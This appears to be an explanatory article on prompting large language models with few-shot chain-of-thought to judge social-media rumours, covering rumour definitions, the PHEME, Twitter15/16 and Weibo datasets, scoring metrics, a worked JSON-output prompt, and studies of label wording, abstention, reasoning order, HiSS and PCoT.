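# Using large language models to judge online rumours: few-shot chain-of-thought verdicts and how well they hold up

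## What counts as a rumour and what the model is asked to decide

A rumour is a claim that circulates before anyone has verified it. Rumours tend to follow wars, disasters and other breaking news, and social media can spread one to many thousands of people before a reporter or an official can check it. Since about 2011, computer scientists have built programs that read posts on Twitter (now X) or Sina Weibo, a similar Chinese service, and try to pick out the rumours or to tell the false ones from the true. The newest programs use a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next and that can follow written instructions. A user gives the model a post, perhaps with a few labelled examples, and asks it to reason in writing. The model returns a verdict, which is its label for the post, and some reasons. The meaning of the verdict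 depends on how "rumour" is defined, and researchers have used the word in at least two ways.

### Rumour, veracity and stance

The older sense of "rumour" comes from social psychology. Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied wartime rumours in the 1940s, and Nicholas DiFonzo and Prashant Bordia later defined rumours as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation". *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, a survey by Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017), keeps the core of this definition, treating a rumour as circulating information that nobody has verified when it is posted. A claim counts as unverified if no evidence supports it, or if no authority or other credible source, such as an eyewitness, has confirmed it.

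A rumour can turn out to be true or false. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016) includes an example of each from November 2014. One rumour was that a museum in Bern would accept a collection of modernist art once kept by the son of a Nazi-era dealer, and the museum did accept it. Another was that Prince would play a secret concert in Toronto. Some people queued for it, but the rumour was false.

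Other researchers use "rumour" to mean a false story. In *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and Procter (2016) call this definition questionable because it replaces the task of finding unverified claims with that of sorting true stories from false ones. Ma, Gao and Wong (2017) use both senses in *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts Using Propagation Structure via Kernel Learning*. They describe rumours as "fake information" in the abstract, then quote DiFonzo and Bordia in the introduction and add that a rumour may turn out to be true.

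Some of the confusion comes from mixing up three tasks. Rumour detection means deciding whether a post is a rumour, that is, whether its claim was unverified when the user posted it. Veracity classification, also called rumour verification, means deciding whether the claim is true, false or still unverified. Stance classification means deciding whether the people who reply believe the claim, usually by sorting replies into those that support it, deny it, query it or merely comment. Researchers don't always use these names consistently, so a paper's title may not show which task the model was given. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes detection from verification and then, for brevity, calls both "rumor detection".

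Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. In the threads that Zubiaga and colleagues studied, users tended to support rumours while their veracity was still open, whether they later proved true or false. Approving replies therefore show what the repliers think, but are only weak evidence that the claim is true. Veracity is also harder to judge than stance. In *All-in-one*, Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) point out that a lay reader can usually infer stance from the text, whereas judging veracity takes context and further knowledge of the story. One of the three researchers, who was not a journalist, tried to label the veracity of rumours that professional journalists had already judged, and agreed with them on 60–65% of the stories. The result comes from one person and one collection, but it gives some idea of how well a careful reader can judge veracity without a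 professional's checking.

### One word in three datasets

Most published scores rest on a handful of datasets, and the label "rumour" does not mean the same in all of them.

PHEME, named after a European research project, follows the older sense. Journalists working with the project tracked events such as the Sydney siege of 2014 and the Charlie Hebdo shooting of 2015. Once the facts had come out, they read timelines of widely retweeted posts and marked each post as a rumour or a non-rumour. They then recorded whether each rumoured story had proved true, proved false or stayed unverified. The extended version that Kochkina and colleagues released contains 6,425 threads from nine events, with 2,402 rumours and 4,023 non-rumours. Of the rumours, 1,067 were true, 638 were false and 697 were unverified. These proportions vary greatly by event. For example, 266 of the 284 rumours about the unrest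 in Ferguson stayed unverified, while 222 of the 229 about the Prince concert were false.

Twitter15 and Twitter16 share one set of four labels: non-rumour, true rumour, false rumour and unverified rumour. Ma and colleagues produced them by relabelling two older collections, and kept the classes nearly equal in size. Twitter15 has 1,490 source posts, between 370 and 374 for each label, and Twitter16 has 818, between 203 and 205 for each. Each event's label came from debunking websites such as Snopes. Each post then took the label of its event, but the label flipped if the post denied the claim, so a post that denies a false rumour is "true" and a post that denies a true rumour is "false". Later users have not always described this correctly. *Jointly embedding the local and global relations of heterogeneous graph* (2019) defines "true rumor" as a post telling people that another post is fake,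 which covers the flipped cases but leaves out posts that passed on something true.

In the Weibo dataset, "rumour" means false. The dataset contains 2,313 rumours and 2,351 non-rumours, 4,664 posts in total. The rumours come from Weibo's community management centre. Users report suspicious posts there, and the platform checks them and labels them true or false, according to *Identifying and Characterizing Active Citizens who Refute Misinformation in Social Media* (2022). The source of the non-rumours is less clear. Mu and colleagues trace them to mainstream news sources. *CED* (2018) uses a larger collection built by the same method, in which the non-rumours are ordinary posts that do not appear at the centre as rumours, so they may never have been checked. Mu and colleagues' table of datasets lists the 2,351 posts as "True rumors", although their text calls them non-rumours.

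An invented example shows the difference. An hour after a small earthquake, before the council has said anything, someone posts, "Hearing that the Northgate bridge is shut, cracks in one of the pillars." The first three rows of the table give the label this post would receive, depending on what happens next. The last row covers a different post, in which a driver writes that the bridge is open and the council later confirms it.

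| Post and outcome | PHEME | Twitter15/16 | Weibo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bridge shut"; council confirms it | rumour, true | true rumour | non-rumour |
| "Bridge shut"; council denies it | rumour, false | false rumour | rumour |
| "Bridge shut"; nobody ever settles it | rumour, unverified | unverified rumour | non-rumour, or absent |
| "Bridge open"; council confirms that | rumour, false | true rumour | non-rumour |

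The last row follows from each dataset's labelling rules. PHEME gives the veracity label to the story, here the false one about a closure, and records the driver's disagreement in a separate annotation of support or denial. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, the denial flips the label. On Weibo, the platform has nothing to debunk.

Timing further complicates the PHEME column. By definition, someone who repeats the claim at five o'clock, after the council has confirmed the closure, is no longer spreading a rumour. But Zubiaga and colleagues explain that the journalists, to keep the work manageable, gave later posts about a story the same label as the first, so the five o'clock post could well be labelled "rumour".

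A language model's answer can therefore be right under one dataset's labels and wrong under another's. "Rumour" is the correct verdict on the first bridge post in PHEME whatever the council says, but on Weibo it is correct only if the council denies the closure. A prompt that asks only "Is this a rumour?" doesn't specify which definition applies.

Researchers also often mix the conventions. In *Detect Rumors in Microblog Posts for Low-Resource Domains via Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2022), the rumours in a set of COVID-19 tweets contain "fact or misinformation to be verified", while those in the matching Weibo set come from the management centre. The experiments then transfer a classifier from older Weibo data, where rumours have been debunked, to the COVID-19 tweets, where they only need checking. Any errors on the tweets may therefore come partly from the change of definition rather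 than from a failure to recognise rumours. Other researchers divide a dataset differently to fit their question. *Evaluating BERT-based Pre-training Language Models for Detecting Misinformation* (2022) uses one version of Twitter16 with 613 rumours and 205 non-rumours, and another that leaves out the unverified posts and the non-rumours and has 205 true and 205 false rumours. Both are called Twitter16, but readers can infer little about performance on one from a score on the other.

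### From hand-made features to prompts

The first detectors used features that researchers chose by hand, such as the words of a post, the number of followers its author had, and how fast it spread. A standard statistical classifier then learned from labelled posts how much weight to give each feature. In 2015, Zhao, Resnick and Mei instead used five search patterns to find sceptical posts of the "is this true?" kind, and treated a cluster of such posts as the sign of a rumour. According to Zubiaga and colleagues, their best method reached a precision of 52% on one dataset and 28% on another. In 2016, *Detecting Rumors from Microblogs with Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues, replaced the hand-made features with a network that processes the posts about an event in order of time and learns its own representation of them. Researchers then turned to the reply tree, the branching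 record of who answered or reposted whom, because replies contain doubts and denials that the post itself lacks. Ma and colleagues classified posts by measuring how similar their trees were, and later groups trained neural networks on the trees directly. One of these networks, Bi-GCN, processes each tree both from the source post down to the replies and from the replies back up.

All of these methods need labelled posts, and they become less accurate on newer posts. When Mu and colleagues split Twitter15 at random into training and test posts, Bi-GCN was right on 83.8% of the test posts; when they trained it on the oldest posts and tested it on the newest, it was right on 41.5%. Labels are also scarce for new events and for most languages, so Lin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Rumor Detection with Propagation Structure via Prompt Learning*, placed the post beside a short sentence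 with a blank in it, had a multilingual model fill the blank, and converted the result into a label. They still tuned part of the model on labelled rumours from another language. From 2023 researchers also began to put the question directly to general-purpose language models, without tuning them. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed work up to June 2026 in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* and found that studies using such models against misinformation multiplied, especially after 2024. A prompted model needs no training set, so an editor can try it on the day a story breaks. It also gives reasons in ordinary language, which a moderator can read and dispute, whereas a conventional classifier gives a label and perhaps a probability.

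### Prompts, demonstrations and chains of thought

A prompt is the text a user gives the model. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the post to judge, with no labelled examples. A few-shot prompt also includes a small number of demonstrations, each a post with its correct label. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, made few-shot prompting widely known. It showed that GPT-3, a very large model for its day, could take on many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A fine-tuned classifier needs no examples in its input because its makers have already adjusted its weights on hundreds or thousands of labelled posts.

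"Zero-shot" has a second meaning in this literature. Lin and colleagues use it for a model trained on many labelled posts in one language and subject, but none in the target language and subject. Zero-shot results in this sense are not comparable with those from a model that has had no training on rumour labels.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Their demonstrations spelled out the steps that led to each answer. Large models then wrote their own steps for a new question and did better on arithmetic and other multi-step problems. For rumours, a demonstration might consist of a post about a supposed gas leak, two sentences noting that the writer names no source and that the fire service has not commented,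 and the label "rumour". Given the bridge post next, the model might write that "hearing that" marks second-hand information and that the post cites nobody, then give the verdict "rumour".

A rationale is the written explanation that accompanies a verdict. It is often the same text as the chain of thought, but if a model gives its verdict first and justifies it afterwards, the rationale comes too late to influence the verdict.

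The bridge rationale addresses only the detection question. It gives reasons to think the claim is unverified, but none to think the bridge is open or closed. To judge veracity, the model would need facts learned in training, replies from people at the scene, or a document supplied in the prompt, because the wording of the post is not enough.

### Scoring the verdicts

Researchers score a model by comparing its verdicts with the labels that annotators gave the posts in the dataset.

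| | Model answers "rumour" | Model answers "non-rumour" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators marked "rumour" | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Annotators marked "non-rumour" | 10 | 70 | 80 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the labels, here 85 out of 100. Precision for the rumour label is the share of the model's "rumour" verdicts that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the actual rumours that the model found: 15 of 20, or 0.75. A model can buy either at the expense of the other, by flagging almost nothing or almost everything, so researchers combine them in F1, their harmonic mean:

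F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The rumour label has an F1 of 0.667. For the non-rumour label, precision is 0.933, recall is 0.875 and F1 is 0.903. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, here 0.785, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

That weighting matters when one label dominates. A program that answers "non-rumour" to all 100 posts has an accuracy of 0.80, only five points below the model in the table, but its F1 for rumours is zero and its macro-F1 is 0.444. Real data can also be lopsided. Kochkina and colleagues count 3,685 comments among the 5,568 posts with stance labels in RumourEval, a set of Twitter threads from a 2017 research competition. Answering "comment" every time would be right 66% of the time, with a macro-F1 of about 0.20. Zubiaga and colleagues note in their survey that evaluation began to include macro-averaged scores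 for this reason as stance research moved to four labels.

They also say that researchers usually score rumour detection on the rumour label alone. Scored that way, the model in the table has an F1 of 0.667, while its macro-F1 for the same verdicts is 0.785. Precision, accuracy and both versions of F1 also change with the share of rumours among the test posts, even if the model remains just as good at recognising rumours and non-rumours.

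## Building a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt

The question "Is this a rumour?" doesn't specify what the label means, which answers the model may give, what counts as a reason, or where a program should look for the verdict. The prompt below specifies all four for rumour detection, using PHEME's definition of a rumour as a claim that nobody had verified when the user posted it. All the posts are invented, and the one to judge is the bridge post used earlier.

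```
TASK
Decide whether the post at the end is a rumour. A post is a rumour
if nobody credible has confirmed its claim, whether or not the
claim is true.
```

The prompt defines a post as a rumour if it passes on a checkable claim without showing that an authority, an eyewitness or another credible source has confirmed it. A post is a non-rumour if it shows such confirmation or makes no checkable claim.

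RULES
Use only the post. Do not add facts from memory.
Tone, capitals and punctuation are not evidence for either label.
Always choose one of the two labels.

OUTPUT
Return one JSON object and nothing else, with these fields in this
order: claim, source, conflicts, missing, verdict.

EXAMPLE 1
Post: I'm told the east wing of Linden Hospital lost power at 14:10
and should have it back by 17:00.
{"claim": "The east wing of Linden Hospital lost power at 14:10.",
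 "source": "Nobody named; 'I'm told' marks second-hand information.",
 "conflicts": "None.",
 "missing": "Word from the hospital or from someone who was there.",
 "verdict": "rumour"}

EXAMPLE 2
Post: IT'S OUT!!! Fire service has confirmed on its own page that
the Carrow Road warehouse fire is OUT. Absolute heroes!!!
{"claim": "The Carrow Road warehouse fire is out.",
 "source": "The fire service, on its own page.",
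 "conflicts": "None.",
 "missing": "A link to the statement.",
 "verdict": "non-rumour"}

EXAMPLE 3
Post: OMG tram crash on Mill Street, three people hurt!!! My cousin
heard all four are in hospital
{"claim": "A tram crash on Mill Street injured several people.",
 "source": "A cousin, who heard it from someone else.",
 "conflicts": "Three people hurt, but four in hospital.",
 "missing": "Word from the police, the tram company or a witness.",
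 "verdict": "rumour"}

EXAMPLE 4
Post: The council ought to grit Harbour Hill before the weekend.
{"claim": "None; the post gives an opinion.",
 "source": "Not applicable.",
 "conflicts": "None.",
 "missing": "Nothing.",
 "verdict": "non-rumour"}

POST TO JUDGE
Hearing that the Northgate bridge is shut, cracks in one of the
pillars.
```

A good answer would look like this:

```
{"claim": "The Northgate bridge is shut and a pillar is cracked.",
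 "source": "Nobody named; 'hearing that' marks second-hand information.",
 "conflicts": "None.",
 "missing": "Word from the council or from someone at the bridge.",
 "verdict": "rumour"}
```

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Task | Fixes the question as detection, not veracity or stance |
| Labels | Gives the test for each verdict |
| Rules | Rules out invented facts, judgements of style and refusals to choose |
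| Output | Puts the reasons before the verdict, in a form a program can read |
| Examples | Show the test at work on two posts for each label |
| Post to judge | Supplies the only new material |

PHEME's journalists could read a whole timeline of posts, but the model is given only one, so the definitions here refer to what that post shows. They are approximate, because a user can invent a statement from the fire service, or a reporter can post a confirmed fact without saying who confirmed it.

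### Defining the task and naming the labels

Published prompts often don't define "rumour". The one in *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) only instructs the model to analyse a series of posts and "determine if it is a rumor".

Models can interpret such a request in opposite ways. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) reports tests of two Chinese models on five PHEME events with basic prompts. DeepSeek-V3 correctly identified 16–42% of the rumours and 78–92% of the non-rumours, while Qwen-Plus identified 87–94% of the rumours but only 19–35% of the non-rumours. On the Charlie Hebdo posts, the two rates average 49% for DeepSeek-V3 and 57% for Qwen-Plus, and random guessing would average 50%. The paper attributes the difference between the models to their training, but one of its examples suggests that leaving "rumour"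 undefined may also have contributed. Asked whether a tweet reporting ten deaths in the Charlie Hebdo shooting was spreading a rumour, a model answered no because the attack was real, apparently taking "rumour" to mean a false story. It also checked whether the attack had happened instead of whether the tweet's death toll was right, and the final toll was 12.

The names of the labels matter too. In the doctoral thesis *Multilingual and Multi-Domain Rumour Stance Classification*, Li (2026) used a prompt without demonstrations to classify the stance of replies, keeping the template fixed and changing only the label words. The label for a reply that backs the rumour, for instance, might be "support", "agree" or "confirm". Li tried 248 sets of label words on RumourEval and scored them with a weighted F2, a variant of F1 that favours recall and here gives most weight to support and denial.

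| Model | Worst label set | Original labels | Best label set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.286 | 0.521 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.320 | 0.480 | 0.584 |
| Flan-T5-xl (3B) | 0.281 | 0.381 | 0.761 |

The original labels were "support", "deny", "query" and "comment". Flan-T5-xl did best with "confirm", "reject", "question" and "neutral", which doubled its score.

Some of that gain is luck, because it comes from the best of 248 attempts on one batch of posts. Li also chose label words without using labelled posts, by picking the set that caused the fewest extreme values in the model's internal activations. On fresh posts, this set improved on the original words by 0.06 for Llama 3, 0.01 for Llama 3.1 and 0.09 for Flan-T5-xl.

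Defining the labels did not reliably fix the problem. On a set of news headlines, explaining each label raised Llama 3's score with its worst label words from 0.388 to 0.560, but lowered Flan-T5-xl's from 0.487 to 0.378. Changing the order of the labels in the prompt had a smaller effect, shifting RumourEval scores by 0.04 to 0.07 on average. These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones may be less sensitive to such changes. Still, testing "rumour", "unconfirmed" and "unverified claim" on a few dozen labelled posts before choosing one takes little effort.

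### Allowing "unverified" or "cannot tell"

"Unverified" describes the claim, while "cannot tell" means the model lacks the information to choose a label. In the worked prompt, "rumour" already covers unverified claims, so the bridge post needs no third label. A veracity prompt may need one, because a model with no evidence often has no basis for answering "true" or "false".

If a prompt offers a third option besides true and false, models may choose it too readily. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to the options for logic questions that all had a definite true or false answer. Three models, including GPT-5.4-nano, lost 19.8 percentage points of accuracy on average and chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. They abstained almost as often when a random word such as "Triangular" replaced "Unknown".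 Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions for which they had chosen "Unknown". Guessing would give 50%, so they could have solved some of these questions, but far from all.

Models also abstain too rarely. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), models could answer that they had too little information, but they gave a verdict on about 90% of political claims. They often did so even when the search had not found the relevant article.

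The prompt's instructions can greatly change how often a model gives a verdict instead of abstaining. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, gave models 84 false health claims, each with the full text of the study it misrepresented, and asked for "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not Enough Information". With a short prompt, GPT-5 answered "Incorrect" 32.5% of the time and abstained 46.8% of the time. With a detailed fact-checking prompt, the figures were 74.6% and 9.5%. Because every claim was false, the result does not show whether GPT-5 judged claims better or was just more inclined to reject them. Claude Opus 4.7 also abstained less with the detailed prompt, but the share of false claims it accepted rose from 32.1% to 38.6%.

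If a prompt allows a third answer, it should define when that answer applies. The checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) uses "refuted" only for claims that the evidence contradicts, and "insufficient" when the evidence doesn't address the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) suggests also listing the inferences a model may draw, because models sometimes abstained even when given the relevant passage. For the bridge post, the list might include the rule that a council notice of normal traffic on the bridge refutes the claimed closure.

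### Choosing demonstrations and writing their rationales

A model can pick up any pattern that the demonstrations share, even an accidental one. If both rumours were in capitals and both non-rumours were calm, the model could learn to label posts by their capitals. The worked prompt therefore has one calm and one excited post for each label. The demonstrations should follow the same definition as the test posts and cover every label. They should also come from different events, so that the prompt does not give away an answer. Zhang and Gao (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, drew four demonstrations at random for a task with six labels, and none of the four was labelled "true" or "false". The number, order and difficulty of the demonstrations can also affect the verdicts.

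Each rationale in the worked prompt covers four things:

- The checkable claim. Writing it out directs attention to what the post asserts, such as ten deaths, and away from the event in general.
- The source. The rationale records who is supposed to know, and whether the user saw the event, read a statement or heard about it from someone else.
- Internal conflicts. Three people hurt and four in hospital cannot both be right, and a reader can spot that without outside knowledge.
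- What is missing. This names the confirmation that would change the verdict. The fire service post lacks a link and is still a non-rumour, so the examples do not suggest that every gap makes a rumour.

A rationale should also use only information that the model will have when it judges a new post. Zhang and Gao's ordinary chain-of-thought demonstrations broke this rule. One cites a US Navy spokesperson who told PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, that a claim was untrue. The model could not obtain a statement like this about the test claim, and the example may have encouraged it to invent one. When Zhang and Gao examined 40 wrong verdicts, they found that 43% of the chains of thought contained invented facts and 60% left parts of the claim unaddressed. They did not test whether the demonstrations caused these errors.

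A rationale about tone, such as "the capitals and exclamation marks suggest a rumour", is the easiest to write but a bad one, because it gives the model a rule that it can apply to any post without considering the claim. Style is also a poor guide to truth. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues in which style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 0.78, but fake from real news with an F1 of only 0.46.

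Models rely on style even when no demonstration teaches them to. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to classify news articles as real or fake, with no demonstrations. They then repeated the test after another model had rewritten the fake articles in the style of CNN or the New York Times and the real ones in the style of tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, and under the strongest of the four attacks every model did worse than chance on every dataset. In a separate test, neutral rewrites did little harm, while sensational or emotional ones cut accuracy to 58–83% of the original. The size of this effect is uncertain, because GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites in the separate test and the sensational ones might have hurt performance on any task. Even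 so, a demonstration that treats tone as evidence would reinforce these models' existing reliance on style.

The full prompt in *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* tells the model to extract the claims first, assess facts separately from style, and treat emotional language as weak evidence. It gives the highest severity score to contradictions of known facts and a lower one to unsupported claims. This ranking suits Weibo, where rumours are false, better than PHEME, where they are unconfirmed, but the paper uses the prompt on both datasets.

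### Putting the reasons before the verdict

Most language models generate each word based on the words before it, so reasons written after the verdict can only justify it. If the reasons come first, the observation that a post names no source can influence the verdict, though it may not.

Whether the verdict or the reasons come first can make little measured difference to accuracy. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tried both orders on 500 real-world claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC, with the evidence supplied. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 69.7% with the verdict first and 72.5% with the reasons first. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell slightly with the reasons first, from 89.5% to 88.0%. Each result comes from a single run, and the gaps amount to about 14 and 7 claims. Qwen3-8B also ran in a mode that reasons at length before answering, so it could work through the evidence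 beforehand with either order.

Devasier's other experiments used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that can fill in its output in any order. This let Devasier insert a wrong verdict and have the model write reasons around it. The reasons supported the wrong verdict in 56% of cases, mostly through faulty logic and sometimes through invented facts, and contradicted it in the other 44%. Devasier then hid words such as "true" and "false" in these reasons and had the model supply a matching verdict. Its verdicts were right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it worked from reasons written by human annotators. LLaDA-8B works differently from most models, but the result suggests that placing bad reasons before a verdict can make verdicts much less accurate.

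### Making the answer readable by a program

Judging thousands of posts requires a program to collect the verdicts, which is harder when models answer in free text. A search for "rumour", for example, also matches "non-rumour". *SLMJury* (2026), in which models mark solutions as correct or incorrect, has the same problem because "incorrect" contains "correct". Its program tries six patterns in turn, starting with a verdict in a marked box and ending with the last mention of either word. If a pattern matches more than once, the program takes the last match, on the assumption that the model's final statement is its verdict.

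If the model answers in JSON, a standard format of named fields, a program can read the verdict field and accept only an exact match with one of the labels. Some answers will still not match, and the researcher has to decide how to count them. *SLMJury* records them as undefined and gives them no credit. In one of Li's experiments, they counted as "comment", the most common stance. Li reports that such answers were very rare, but counting them this way makes a formatting error look like a judgement, and often a correct one.

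Programs can also change the model's verdicts. The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* replaces a verdict with "not enough information" if it fails certain validation rules, which are meant to let a reader trace each verdict to a passage. Of the 33 abstentions the paper examined, the model itself had abstained in 15, and a rule had overridden its verdict in the other 18. On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced accuracy from 71% to 65%. It therefore makes sense to store the model's raw answer next to the final label, so that a researcher can tell whether an error came from the model or the rules.

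### Splitting the claim: hierarchical step-by-step prompting

The four reasoning fields in the worked prompt suit a short post with one main claim. Zhang and Gao designed a more elaborate structure, hierarchical step-by-step (HiSS) prompting, for judging the veracity of news claims. The model first splits the claim into subclaims. For each one, it writes a question and marks whether it is confident of the answer. If it is not, a program pauses the model, sends the question to Google and pastes the top result into the prompt. The model can then write further questions before moving to the next subclaim, and it gives a verdict at the end. The prompt includes four demonstrations of the whole procedure.

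One test claim was that 57% of US federal spending goes to the military and 1% to food and agriculture. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model repeated both figures, attributed them to the Congressional Budget Office and answered "true". With HiSS, it considered the two figures separately. It answered from memory that defence takes about a sixth of spending, searched for the food figure and found about 5% for food and nutrition programmes, and correctly answered "false".

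Zhang and Gao tested the method on RAWFC, which has three labels based on Snopes articles, and LIAR, which has six based on PolitiFact. They used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. Their F1 combines the average precision and average recall over all labels, so it differs slightly from macro-F1 as defined above.

| Method | RAWFC | LIAR |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations without reasoning | 48.5 | 27.0 |
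| Ordinary chain of thought | 44.4 | 23.7 |
| Chain of thought with one search for the claim | 49.2 | 25.4 |
| ReAct (alternating reasoning and searches) | 49.8 | 31.0 |
| HiSS | 53.9 | 37.5 |
| Best fine-tuned classifier | 52.0 | 29.5 |

Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did worse than prompting without reasoning, while HiSS beat the best fine-tuned classifier. Much of its advantage on RAWFC came from the searches. In a separate comparison on that dataset, HiSS scored 54.4 with search and 49.8 without it. The score fell by 1.5 points without the split into subclaims and by 2.9 without the questions about each subclaim. The model is now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

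Splitting a post into subclaims can still help with rumours. The bridge post claims that the bridge is shut and that a pillar is cracked, and the council might confirm the first without mentioning the second. The prompt then needs a rule for combining the verdicts on them, such as treating the whole post as a rumour if one subclaim is unconfirmed. HiSS has no such rule and leaves the final judgement to the model.

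### Looking for persuasion first: PCoT

In *PCoT*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) proposed persuasion-augmented chain of thought, which uses two prompts and no demonstrations. The first prompt defines six persuasion strategies: attacks on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, calls to act or think in a certain way, and manipulative wording. The model decides whether each one occurs in the text and explains why. It then receives a second prompt containing the text and this analysis, and decides whether the text is disinformation.

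The researchers tested PCoT with five models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, on five English datasets. Two of the datasets contained only articles published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have seen those articles in training. Average F1 rose from 0.711 with ordinary prompts to 0.815 with PCoT. The gain was larger for articles (0.715 to 0.842) than for social media posts (0.700 to 0.758). Doing both steps in a single prompt gave 0.765, so the separate analysis helped. The detailed list of strategies added less, since the models still averaged 0.791 with only a general definition of persuasion.

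Credible texts also use persuasion, however, so its presence does not prove a text false. The models found at least one strategy in 92% of the disinformation and 72% of the credible texts. Where they found none, PCoT's F1 was only 0.392, against 0.368 for ordinary prompts. Part of the drop occurs because disinformation is rarer among such texts, and F1 tends to be lower for a rare label. But PCoT also has little evidence to use when the models find no persuasion. Modzelewski and colleagues note that false statements without persuasion may escape detection and that these need fact-checking.

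That limits PCoT's use for rumours. The researchers define disinformation as false or misleading content spread deliberately to cause harm or make a profit, whereas many rumours come from people merely passing on what they have heard. The bridge post attacks nobody and calls for nothing, so a search for persuasion would probably find none. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) takes a similar approach, asking the model to analyse malicious intent before it gives a verdict. This improved detection with prompts that had no demonstrations, across five models, six datasets and seven languages, but it too depends on a motive that is absent when someone makes an honest mistake.

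## Whether examples and written reasoning raise accuracy

The worked prompt includes examples and asks the model to reason, and both make each verdict slower and more expensive. To find out whether they raise accuracy enough to justify this, a researcher has to run four versions of a prompt on the same posts: a plain one, one with examples, one that asks for reasoning, and one with both. Few studies have done this, and most of the closest ones used fake news or other misinformation instead of rumours. In these studies, the same change sometimes raised one model's accuracy by more than ten points and lowered another's by as much.

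### An early test with GPT-3.5

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Content and Propagation for Misinformation Detection*, tested all four versions on GPT-3.5, two sizes of GLM (a Chinese and English family from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu) and Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. These models are now several generations old. They had to label news articles as true or fake. The researchers collected 833 English articles from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, drew the examples from 2020 and 2021, and tested the models on articles from 2022 onwards.

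The researchers wrote three plain prompts and reported the best result. To test chain of thought, they added "think step by step" to these prompts, so they probably did not test examples with written rationales like those in the worked prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and prompt | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain | 88.95 | 68.80 | 70.37 |
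| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 83.72 | 87.21 | 89.24 |
| GLM-6B, plain | 73.47 | 68.22 | 73.76 |
| GLM-6B, chain of thought | 72.38 | 59.30 | 69.77 |
| GLM-130B, plain | 75.88 | 70.93 | 76.16 |
| GLM-130B, chain of thought | 72.81 | 58.14 | 70.64 |
| Llama 2 7B, plain | 54.36 | 63.08 | 59.01 |
| Llama 2 7B, chain of thought | 56.10 | 72.97 | 70.64 |

GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 89.24%, with three examples and chain of thought, but the plain prompt with no examples scored almost as well, at 88.95%. If the test set contained 344 articles, these scores correspond to 307 and 306 correct answers, a difference of one article. Two other scores, 83.72% and 87.21%, also match whole numbers out of 344 (288 and 300), though a few figures in the table, such as 68.80% and 73.47%, fit 343 better, perhaps because one answer was unusable. For GPT-3.5, then, reasoning mostly recovered the accuracy lost by adding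 examples.

GLM showed the opposite pattern. When the prompt contained an example, asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by another 9 points for the smaller GLM model and 13 for the larger one, but raised it by 18 points for GPT-3.5. Adding an example and asking for reasoning both improved Llama 2's accuracy, but it started close to chance. In prompts without examples, adding a definition of misinformation raised GLM-6B's accuracy from 73.47% to 81.69% and lowered GPT-3.5's from 88.95% to 77.49%.

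Examples helped GPT-3.5 a little on Twitter15, which does contain rumours, but the model did badly with or without them. Given only the source posts and asked to choose among the four labels, it was right on 36.3% of them with no examples, 37.8% with one and 41.4% with three. Random guessing would give 25%.

### Which examples, and in what order

In the original prompts, all the fake articles came before the true ones. Chen and colleagues suspected that this order made it harder for the models to learn the difference, so they tried two changes. First, they alternated fake and true articles. Second, they used hard examples, which they found by having the model judge the training articles with several prompts and keeping those it consistently got wrong. They presented these with their correct labels, also alternating fake and true.

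Both remedies raised accuracy, and for GPT-3.5 the gain was larger than the published averages suggest. The paper's average for the original prompts includes the score with no examples, while the averages for the remedies do not. Every average accuracy in the table below covers only prompts with one, two, three and five examples.

| Model | Original order | Alternated | Hard and alternated |
|---|---|---|---|
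| GPT-3.5 | 71.7 | 77.8 | 87.3 |
| GLM-6B | 73.8 | 77.5 | 80.5 |
| GLM-130B | 74.6 | 77.6 | 80.0 |
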